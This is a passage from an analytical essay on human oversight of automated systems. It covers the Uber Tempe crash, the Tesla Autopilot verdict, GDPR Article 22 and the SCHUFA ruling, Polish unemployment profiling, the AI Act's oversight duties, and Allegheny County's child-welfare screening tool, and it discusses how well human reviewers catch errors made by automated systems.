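Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving, or almost 11 minutes, looking down toward where she had put the phone. One of these glances, on the stretch of road where she later hit Herzberg, lasted 26.5 seconds. Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that operators used to report problems, but the tablet's records show no interaction at that time.

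Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person, after introducing a tablet that made recording easier. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two safety drivers.

As a rough estimate, if two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently of each other, both would be looking away about 12% of the time (0.34 × 0.34). This probably understates the benefit of a second person, since few people would watch television at work with a colleague in the next seat. But a colleague who is recording events isn't always watching the road.

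Uber could have found out what its operators were doing, because every car had a camera facing them. Managers told the NTSB that they seldom looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who broke the rule against using phones. Uber's policy was to dismiss people for this, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

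Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation, so nobody can work out how common phone use was. Still, 18 cases from infrequent checks should have suggested a wider problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had earned a performance reward a few months earlier for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

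Arizona checked even less. An order its governor had issued that month required a written statement about safety and legal compliance only from companies testing cars with nobody inside. Uber's car had an operator on board, so the company never sent one. The EDPS's worry that relying on a person leads to less careful testing seems to apply to regulators as well.

### How the authorities divided responsibility

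The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" of the crash. It said Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and failing to deal with their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors.

The NTSB doesn't assign blame, even though that ordering makes the operator look like the main culprit. Federal law also bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The agency addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber.

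Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County, according to ABC15's *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe*. In March 2019 Yavapai's prosecutor, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her office gave no further explanation, the law firm Jones Day (2019) notes, which makes the decision hard to assess. It can be difficult to prove that a company committed a crime even when its safety practices are poor, but Polk didn't say whether that was her reason.

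The case against Vasquez then went back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020 (Shepardson, Reuters). That charge carried at least a year in prison (ABC15). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2023). If she completed the probation, the conviction could become a misdemeanour.

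Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, Fortune (2019) reported. But only Vasquez was convicted of a crime, and her plea meant that no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's.

### Was Vasquez a "moral crumple zone"?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She developed the idea from older cases, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

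Much about the Tempe crash fits this pattern. Vasquez had no say over how the software tracked pedestrians, whether the Volvo's automatic braking stayed enabled or whether a second operator rode with her. Uber made all of those decisions, and several of them made her attention both more important and harder to sustain.

The NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", which is closely related to automation bias. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had been involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but in all but four, another vehicle had hit the test car. Operators would have had very little reason, from experience, to think that looking away for five seconds could kill someone.

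However, Vasquez could have taken control of the car at once by touching the brake or steering wheel, both of which worked. She had finished at least three weeks of training, and the NTSB ruled out tiredness and a lack of knowledge about the system as factors. Uber paid her to watch the road, told her not to use a phone, and taught her that the software could fail.

She probably had time to act as well. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Herzberg appears in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found visibility much better than in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the car could see a stand-in from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at only 5 mph and knew where to look, but the result still makes it hard to argue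 that Herzberg was invisible.

Putting on a television show is also different from losing concentration, because a person can leave a phone in a bag but can't simply decide to stay alert for hours. If Uber's failings excused Vasquez completely, employees would owe strangers no care whenever their employer was careless too, which seems wrong.

Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, and Uber could probably have prevented it by leaving on the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would have stopped the car or nearly stopped it. Vasquez was therefore not a pure case of a moral crumple zone, because she deserved part of the blame she received. Elish's idea applies better to how the blame was distributed, since prosecutors charged Vasquez for her decision in the car but did not charge Uber for its decisions about the car.

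### Benavides v. Tesla: a jury divides the fault

A Florida jury made the comparison that the Arizona courts didn't. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

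In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, leaving most of the fault with McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The other $200 million, more than four-fifths of the total, is punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

The verdict is still under appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set it aside, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot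 crash verdict*). That limit would be about $128 million, based on the compensation Tesla owes.

The two sides disagree about what a manufacturer owes people who misuse its product. A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The victims' side answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

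Inattention was foreseeable, which weakens the carmakers' argument. After a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB had already urged six manufacturers of driver-assistance systems to better detect whether drivers were paying attention and to alert those who weren't. A company that can predict a kind of recklessness and cheaply make it rarer has some responsibility for what follows. It is harder to say how much, and the 33% figure is one jury's judgement in one case.

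The Florida verdict doesn't show that Uber should have faced criminal charges. A civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the blame, while a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty and needs much stronger proof to convict. McGee was also a customer, with none of Vasquez's training. If Tesla did mislead him about Autopilot, he had a partial excuse that she lacked.

### When it is fair to blame the monitor

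The two crashes suggest what an organisation should provide before it blames a person for failing to intervene.

The operator needs enough time between the moment an attentive person could recognise the danger and the last moment when acting would help. That interval has to be long enough for someone who has been watching an uneventful road for an hour, not just for a driver expecting trouble. Vasquez probably had enough time, but not much.

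The operator also needs a warning early enough to act on. Uber's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, which gave Vasquez no realistic chance to respond. An alarm at 1.2 seconds, when the software first identified an emergency, might also have been too late, but the Volvo's own system would have given her 2.5 seconds. The software gives no warning of failures it doesn't detect, and catching those is part of the operator's job. That is a reason to tell operators plainly what the software can't do, as Uber did in its training and as the plaintiffs say Tesla failed to do.

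Working controls are the easiest condition to check, and both drivers appear to have had them.

Finally, the organisation has to monitor the operator's attention and act on what it finds. Uber failed most clearly here. Under a written ban on phones, operators have to resist a temptation that the job creates, and Uber already had evidence that some of them weren't resisting it. If Uber had reviewed the recordings regularly, warned Vasquez and kept a second person in the car, it would be much easier to blame the crash mainly on her.

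Uber showed that these conditions were achievable when it resumed testing in December 2018. It put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and let its own software brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and didn't hit Herzberg. But by the time of the NTSB's report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

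## European law: what the reviewer must be able to do

Two European Union laws deal directly with human review of automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, which gives organisations a reason to involve a person. The AI Act of 2024 lists what that person must be able to do when a system is high-risk. Some of its requirements, such as working controls and knowledge of the system's limits, cover things that mattered in the Uber crash.

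### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. An organisation may still let a computer decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

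A reviewer can therefore take part before or after the decision. Involvement beforehand may remove the decision from Article 22 altogether, while review afterwards is a safeguard for someone the computer has already turned down. An organisation that involves a clerk before the decision can avoid the duty to offer a reviewer later, which makes it tempting to appoint a clerk who does very little. Green (2022) writes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that, on a literal reading, any nominal human involvement would be enough.

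Regulators have tried to rule this out through guidance. In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together Europe's data protection authorities, wrote that human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Britain's Information Commissioner's Office wrote in 2020 that a decision still falls under Article 22 if someone has merely "rubber-stamped" it. Green reports that both want reviewers who have the authority and competence to override the system and who weigh its recommendation against all the other relevant information. A doctor who signs 50 denials in 10 seconds wouldn't meet that standard, because that leaves no time to weigh anything else.

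Britain has since put the idea into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

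The same Act relaxes the rules so that organisations may make most automated decisions if they provide safeguards. Tighter restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The test therefore matters less for whether a company may automate and more for whether the person affected can demand an explanation and a second look. The test sets no minimum time per case and no threshold for how often reviewers must disagree with the system.

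### The SCHUFA ruling: when a score is the decision

A reviewer may also work for a different organisation from the one that runs the system. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling.

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores, which estimate how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She challenged the rejection in a Wiesbaden court,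 which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU went through the three conditions in Article 22:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- It must rest solely on automated processing. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden already described it as automated.
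- It must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score is too low, the bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases".

The court concluded that the score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. It also pointed out that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain a score whose workings it didn't know, while SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duty to explain anything.

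Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether Germany's law on credit scoring provides one, and that court had already expressed serious doubts.

The ruling makes liability laundering harder, because a company that supplies a decisive score can't avoid Article 22 by pointing to a bank clerk who acts on it. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The answer might differ for a lender that often approved people with low scores, and the court didn't say how often would be enough.

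The legal test measures how closely outcomes follow the score. This is a sensible basis for deciding who owes the applicant an explanation, but a poor one for judging the quality of the bank's review. As with the Spanish police officers who nearly always followed Viogén, a high refusal rate can't show whether the bank's staff read the files.

### Why Polish clerks rarely changed the computer's result

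Poland's former system for profiling the unemployed assigned each person one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks had formal authority to override the system but rarely did.

*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes the procedure, which used 24 questions. The software already held eight of the answers, such as age, gender and education. A clerk entered the other sixteen during an interview, choosing from fixed lists. The software gave each answer or combination of answers between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant the person was less employable. It added up the points under two headings, distance from the labour market and readiness to enter it. It then multiplied the totals by coefficients and compared the result with fixed cut-offs. The clerk could accept or change the profile the software recommended.

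According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 results, while Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put corrections below 4%. AlgorithmWatch reports that the clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They also had to justify their decisions only when they departed from the computer's advice. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, adds that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. The EDPS noted that managers in some offices discouraged or forbade such changes.

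These are mostly features of the workplace, so automation bias isn't the only explanation for a low override rate. *How Context Matters*, which studied the same system, makes the broader point that policy, organisation, professional role and technology all affect how well frontline staff can oversee a machine.

An override rate can't establish the detection rate, but a very low one does put a ceiling on it. Errors caught are only a part of all overrides, so

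detection rate ≤ override rate ÷ share of outputs that are wrong.

If 5% of the Polish profiles were wrong and clerks changed 1% of all profiles, they caught at most 20% of the errors, even if every change was right. If they had changed 4%, they could have caught at most 80%.

The recorded changes leave out some of the clerks' influence, though. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that clerks also made judgements while entering the answers. One counsellor had no suitable option for people whose real obstacle was having no registered address, so she ticked "too much competition". When people said they would commute three hours a day only if the pay was good, the clerk had to decide quickly whether that counted as readiness. Such choices could alter a profile without appearing as an override. They also gave the ministry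 misleading data, since a file could list competition as the obstacle and omit the missing address.

Most of the clerks couldn't have caught the system's biggest problem. The law required help to be appropriate to a person's needs, but internal documents that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained show that the labour ministry adjusted the formula until it divided people in proportions fixed in advance.

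| Profile | First target | Later target | Reported share | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20% | 15% | 2% | Job placement, plus some other services if justified |
| II | 60% | 70% | 65% | The widest range, subject to funding |
| III | 20% | 15% | 33% | No regular programmes |

The shares reported by HIIG suggest that the formula missed the ministry's own targets, and that about twice as many people as planned ended up in the group with the least help. The ministry expected the change from its first targets to its second to affect more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. A clerk interviewing one person at a time couldn't see this, especially as the ministry kept the formula secret until a court ruled it was public information.

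AlgorithmWatch reports that unemployed people had no right to challenge the computer's decision or demand human intervention, even though a clerk nominally made the final choice.

The clerks' dissatisfaction reached the government. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. But it took outside institutions to end profiling. The state audit office found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, should have specified which personal data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

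### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Its high-risk category includes many systems for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. The Act probably wouldn't have covered the Polish tool, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of any kind, including such systems.

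Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the reviewer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
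- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Much of this matches the conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues. A reviewer who can understand the system and interpret its output has epistemic access, and being able to override or stop the system gives the reviewer causal power. But a provider can't control what happens in a deployer's office, so Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A manager who forbade staff to override a high-risk system would find it hard to argue that the staff had that authority.

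The Act does much less to prevent overload and bad incentives. It sets no minimum time per case and doesn't prohibit targets that reward speed. A regulator should probably read "necessary support" to include enough time, but the text doesn't clearly require that reading. The requirement that reviewers be aware of automation bias is also weak if nobody checks whether awareness changes what they do.

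The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Past police errors justify this caution. London police using live facial recognition judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were, according to research cited by Green, and Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a clearly wrong match.

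The requirement to check separately matters as much as the number of people. The Greek teachers in the marking experiment stayed close to a wrong mark even when they thought a colleague had given it, so a second officer who has seen the first one's answer may add little. The rule also has a large exception, because EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate. A false match in those settings can get someone arrested or deported.

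None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July and postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit and recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

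### How a reviewer's findings should reach the provider

The AI Act also creates a feedback channel, which the GDPR lacks. A bank employee might notice, for example, that a credit model keeps lowering the scores of applicants with seasonal jobs who repay reliably.

Article 26 requires the bank to take the first step by monitoring the system and, where relevant, informing the provider. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use of the system.

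The provider must have a system for collecting and analysing data on how its product performs throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements (Article 72), including those in Article 14. So a provider that learns reviewers almost never notice a particular kind of error ought to ask whether people can still oversee its product effectively.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, grave disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The deadline is shorter for deaths (10 days) and for the most serious disruptions (two days). The provider must then investigate the incident and take corrective action.

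In principle, then, a reviewer's observation can reach the model curators and lead to a change, but the channel is weaker for routine mistakes than for grave harm. The bank doesn't have to send the provider every override, and "where relevant" gives it considerable discretion to leave out a few corrected applications. A pattern of illegal discrimination could count as a serious incident, but a reviewer who handles one applicant at a time may never see the pattern. The Act also doesn't require the provider to reply to the employee who raised the problem, so she may not learn whether anyone looked into it.

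### No required detection rate

Neither the GDPR, the AI Act nor the British statute requires an organisation to measure the share of errors its reviewers catch. The AI Act comes closest. It requires providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but that figure describes the system without the reviewer. It also requires some deployers, including public bodies and lenders, to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and describe how they will carry out human oversight, but a description can be complete even if the oversight fails. The best legal argument for measurement rests on the word "effectively" in Article 14, because a provider could hardly know that people can oversee its system effectively without having tested some of them.

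An experiment by the European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, shows that such tests are feasible. In its 2025 study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

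The participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Those who worked with the fair system made less gender-biased choices, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In this experiment, correcting the system improved equal treatment more than having a person oversee a biased one.

In follow-up interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override. This suggests that failure to notice was only part of the problem. Some participants may have lacked, in Sterz and colleagues' terms, the intention to reduce this risk, and nothing in Article 14 would give them that intention. An experiment with invented applicants can't show how often this happens in real banks, but any bank could test its own staff in a similar way, using matched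 applications that differ only in gender.

### Green's objection and Laux's alternative

Green thinks lawmakers have relied on human review without good evidence that it works. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and material on risk scores used by American courts and child welfare agencies. Of these, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that the person keeps discretion, and seven call for meaningful involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely.

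He makes two arguments. The first is that people are bad at the task. They follow wrong recommendations and reject right ones, and giving them more discretion can make decisions worse. American judges often override recommendations to release a defendant before trial, which has raised detention rates. They also tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The overrides are not necessarily mistakes, because a judge who detains more people may worry more about crime than the tool's designers did. The racial difference between defendants with the same score is much harder to defend.

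Second, he argues that the promise of review makes bad systems acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in sentencing because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. The Wisconsin court did so while acknowledging that the tool, COMPAS, was imperfect. If judges can't reliably tell when a score is wrong, that freedom protects defendants less than the courts assumed, but it still helps the tool survive a legal challenge. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who made the final decision, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

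The second argument depends on the first, for which the evidence is mixed. Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His evidence is good reason not to assume that review works, but some reviewers do catch errors, and an agency can find out whether its own do.

His remedy requires this. Under what he calls institutional oversight, an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and give empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Of the proposals discussed here, this comes nearest to requiring a measured detection rate. Its weakness is that approval comes before use, and reviewers who did well in a trial may do worse after a year of heavy caseloads. An agency would therefore need to repeat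 the test.

Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable but draws a different conclusion. Because democracies don't assume that officials are competent and honest, they make them give reasons, limit their terms, have them decide jointly and let courts review what they do. Laux proposes treating the people who oversee AI the same way. He also criticises the AI Act for asking for competent overseers while giving little guidance on how to make oversight effective. The two-person check for biometric matches is a small example of the joint decisions he proposes.

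The Polish case shows that the two proposals address different failures. Laux's principles might have helped with the clerks. If they had needed to give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, following the computer would no longer have been easier. But changing how the clerks worked would not have revealed that the ministry had fixed the proportions in advance. Parliament and the public discussed the law that introduced profiling, but the ministry developed the formula in private. Green's public review would have had to cover the formula itself, and the ministry would have had to defend its 60% target before anyone lost access to training because of it.

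## Child-abuse hotline screening in Allegheny County: when workers overrule the score

Some of the best evidence against Green's doubts about human oversight comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, hotline staff have seen a computer-generated risk score when deciding which families to investigate. For a while, a technical fault made some scores wrong, which gave researchers a rare chance to see how staff responded to them.

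### What the score predicts and who can depart from it

When a teacher or relative calls the hotline about a child, a call screener takes the report, looks up the family in county records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. The rules require an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, but many calls are harder to judge. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the county took more than 10,000 calls about general welfare concerns in 2016, and that some of these concerns come from poverty rather than abuse.

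The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives each of these reports a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which ran until late 2018, as two models. One estimated how likely someone was to report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. The other estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years if it did. Both models used county records about the people involved, not what the caller had just said. Those records included earlier child welfare cases, criminal history, public mental health care and welfare benefits.

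The screener and the supervisor see a single number, the highest score from either model for any child in the report. They don't see which records produced it. If a child's foster care score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor can still decide not to investigate, but this requires an extra approval step. For lower scores, staff can depart from the tool freely.

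Accounts differ on whether screeners form their own view before seeing the score. Cheng and colleagues say that screeners made a recommendation and then ran the tool. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) instead describes the score as one of the things screeners consider in making the recommendation.

### The fault that showed staff wrong scores

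The fault was in how the software looked up a family's records during a call. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several earlier cases could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from corrected data and found that most of the scores staff had seen were right or close, but some were far off. Deliberately showing staff wrong scores for real families as an experiment would be unethical.

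The researchers left out reports that had no score, reports that staff had to investigate under the rules, and reports about families already under investigation. This left 11,802 reports.

The researchers first checked whether staff used the tool. The share of reports that staff investigated stayed at about 45% after its introduction, probably because the county was already investigating as many as its resources allowed. But staff chose different families to investigate. Among cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

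Staff followed the "mandatory" label less often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all cases with the label, but only 57% of those given it by mistake.

Staff reacted more strongly to scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Staff were less discerning when a score was too high, except at the very top of the scale.

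The 57% figure means that staff declined to investigate 43% of the wrongly labelled cases. This is a kind of detection rate, but interpreting it also requires knowing how often staff rejected correctly calculated labels. Out of every 100 cases labelled mandatory, staff declined to investigate 34. If half of those 34 were wrongly labelled, about 40 of the 100 labels would have had to be wrong, because 43% of 40 is about 17. Since most scores were roughly right, staff probably rejected more correctly calculated labels than faulty ones.

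Those decisions weren't necessarily mistakes. A family with a long history can score 20 when the caller describes nothing that amounts to abuse. But De-Arteaga and colleagues' study mainly shows that staff responded to miscalculated scores, and provides less evidence about how often they made the right decision for the child.

### What the staff knew and the model didn't

Staff could correct for a fault without suspecting one. They had the caller's account, which the model never used, and they could open the county's records, which still had the correct values for information the software had read as zero. A screener who saw three earlier cases there had a reason to investigate, whatever the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit both sources, and add that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed.

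One result suggests that staff relied mainly on this outside information. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same proportion whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Taken literally, this means the displayed score did not affect whether staff investigated those families, which is hard to reconcile with the jump from 58% to 71% when the county introduced the tool. Large errors in the score were uncommon, so the result may rest on few cases.

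De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired after the tool's introduction would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found some reason for concern: less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool. Following a mostly correct score isn't a fault in itself, and senior workers were also far more likely to investigate in general, which has its own drawbacks. Still, the difference is what one would expect if staff turnover gradually eroded the protection experienced workers provide, as Bainbridge's argument about lost practice predicts.

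### Racial disparities with and without the workers' discretion

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the tool's scores. They assumed that an automated system would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. In April 2022 the county told them that their data contained errors and sent a new set. The table uses results from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), which repeated the work with the new data.

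| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 1.18 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 1.16 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 1.36 |

Staff kept the tool from widening the racial gap, which stayed about as large as it had been before the tool. The gap would have grown a good deal if the county had automated the decisions.

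The comparison isn't quite fair to the tool, because the simulated policy would have investigated 58% of all children, more than the staff did and probably more than the county could afford. A higher cut-off might have produced a different gap. But the tool's ratio is also clearly worse than the staff's, so the extra investigations don't explain the whole gap in points.

A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the decisions were better. If children in one group are in more danger, investigating them more often could be right. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think that either the tool or the staff can be called more accurate. With the original data, the tool alone made the "accurate" decision for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%, but with the new data the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%.

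The measure is doubtful because it scores staff on how well they predict the same outcome as the tool. Staff are often trying to judge whether a child is in danger now, while the tool estimates what the child welfare system will do over the next two years. A post by the research group GroupLens (2022) quotes a worker who saw no connection between someone's imprisonment ten years earlier and the family's present situation. If Black parents are more likely to have old criminal records, discounting those records would narrow the gap even if nobody intended that.

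### What staff were told, and how the tool changed

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. After five years of use, the tool was still a source of tension, and many workers considered it a missed opportunity to complement their own abilities. How much they relied on it depended on what they knew about the family, what they believed the tool could do, and the pressure they felt from the organisation to use it.

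Workers' beliefs about the tool mattered because they had little information to base them on. *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, by the technology company CAI, reports that caseworkers who received limited information about the scores developed their own theories about the model and sometimes worked together to reverse-engineer it. Such guesswork is a poor way to learn when to overrule a score. A screener who has already taken a father's old conviction into account can't tell whether a score of 19 reflects something new or the same conviction again.

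The lack of detail may also have let the fault last longer. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs, because someone could have noticed a zero for a family with a thick file. They also warn that staff who trusted the displayed inputs might have stopped opening the file. Staff compensated for the fault one family at a time, but the model curators didn't learn from this that the database queries were broken.

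*Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) credits the tool's second version partly to an independent evaluation. The county also hired a consulting firm to study how screeners perceived the tool, and published the report in 2018. Such studies can bring workers' objections to the developers, but they come years apart. A feedback channel would let a screener report a suspicious score the same day and find out what caused it.

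### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of the Allegheny studies shows whether children were better off. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested this with a similar tool in a large Colorado county. For 17 months from November 2020, the tool showed scores only for randomly chosen households. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and agreed on whether to investigate. They didn't have to look at the score, but their notes record it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

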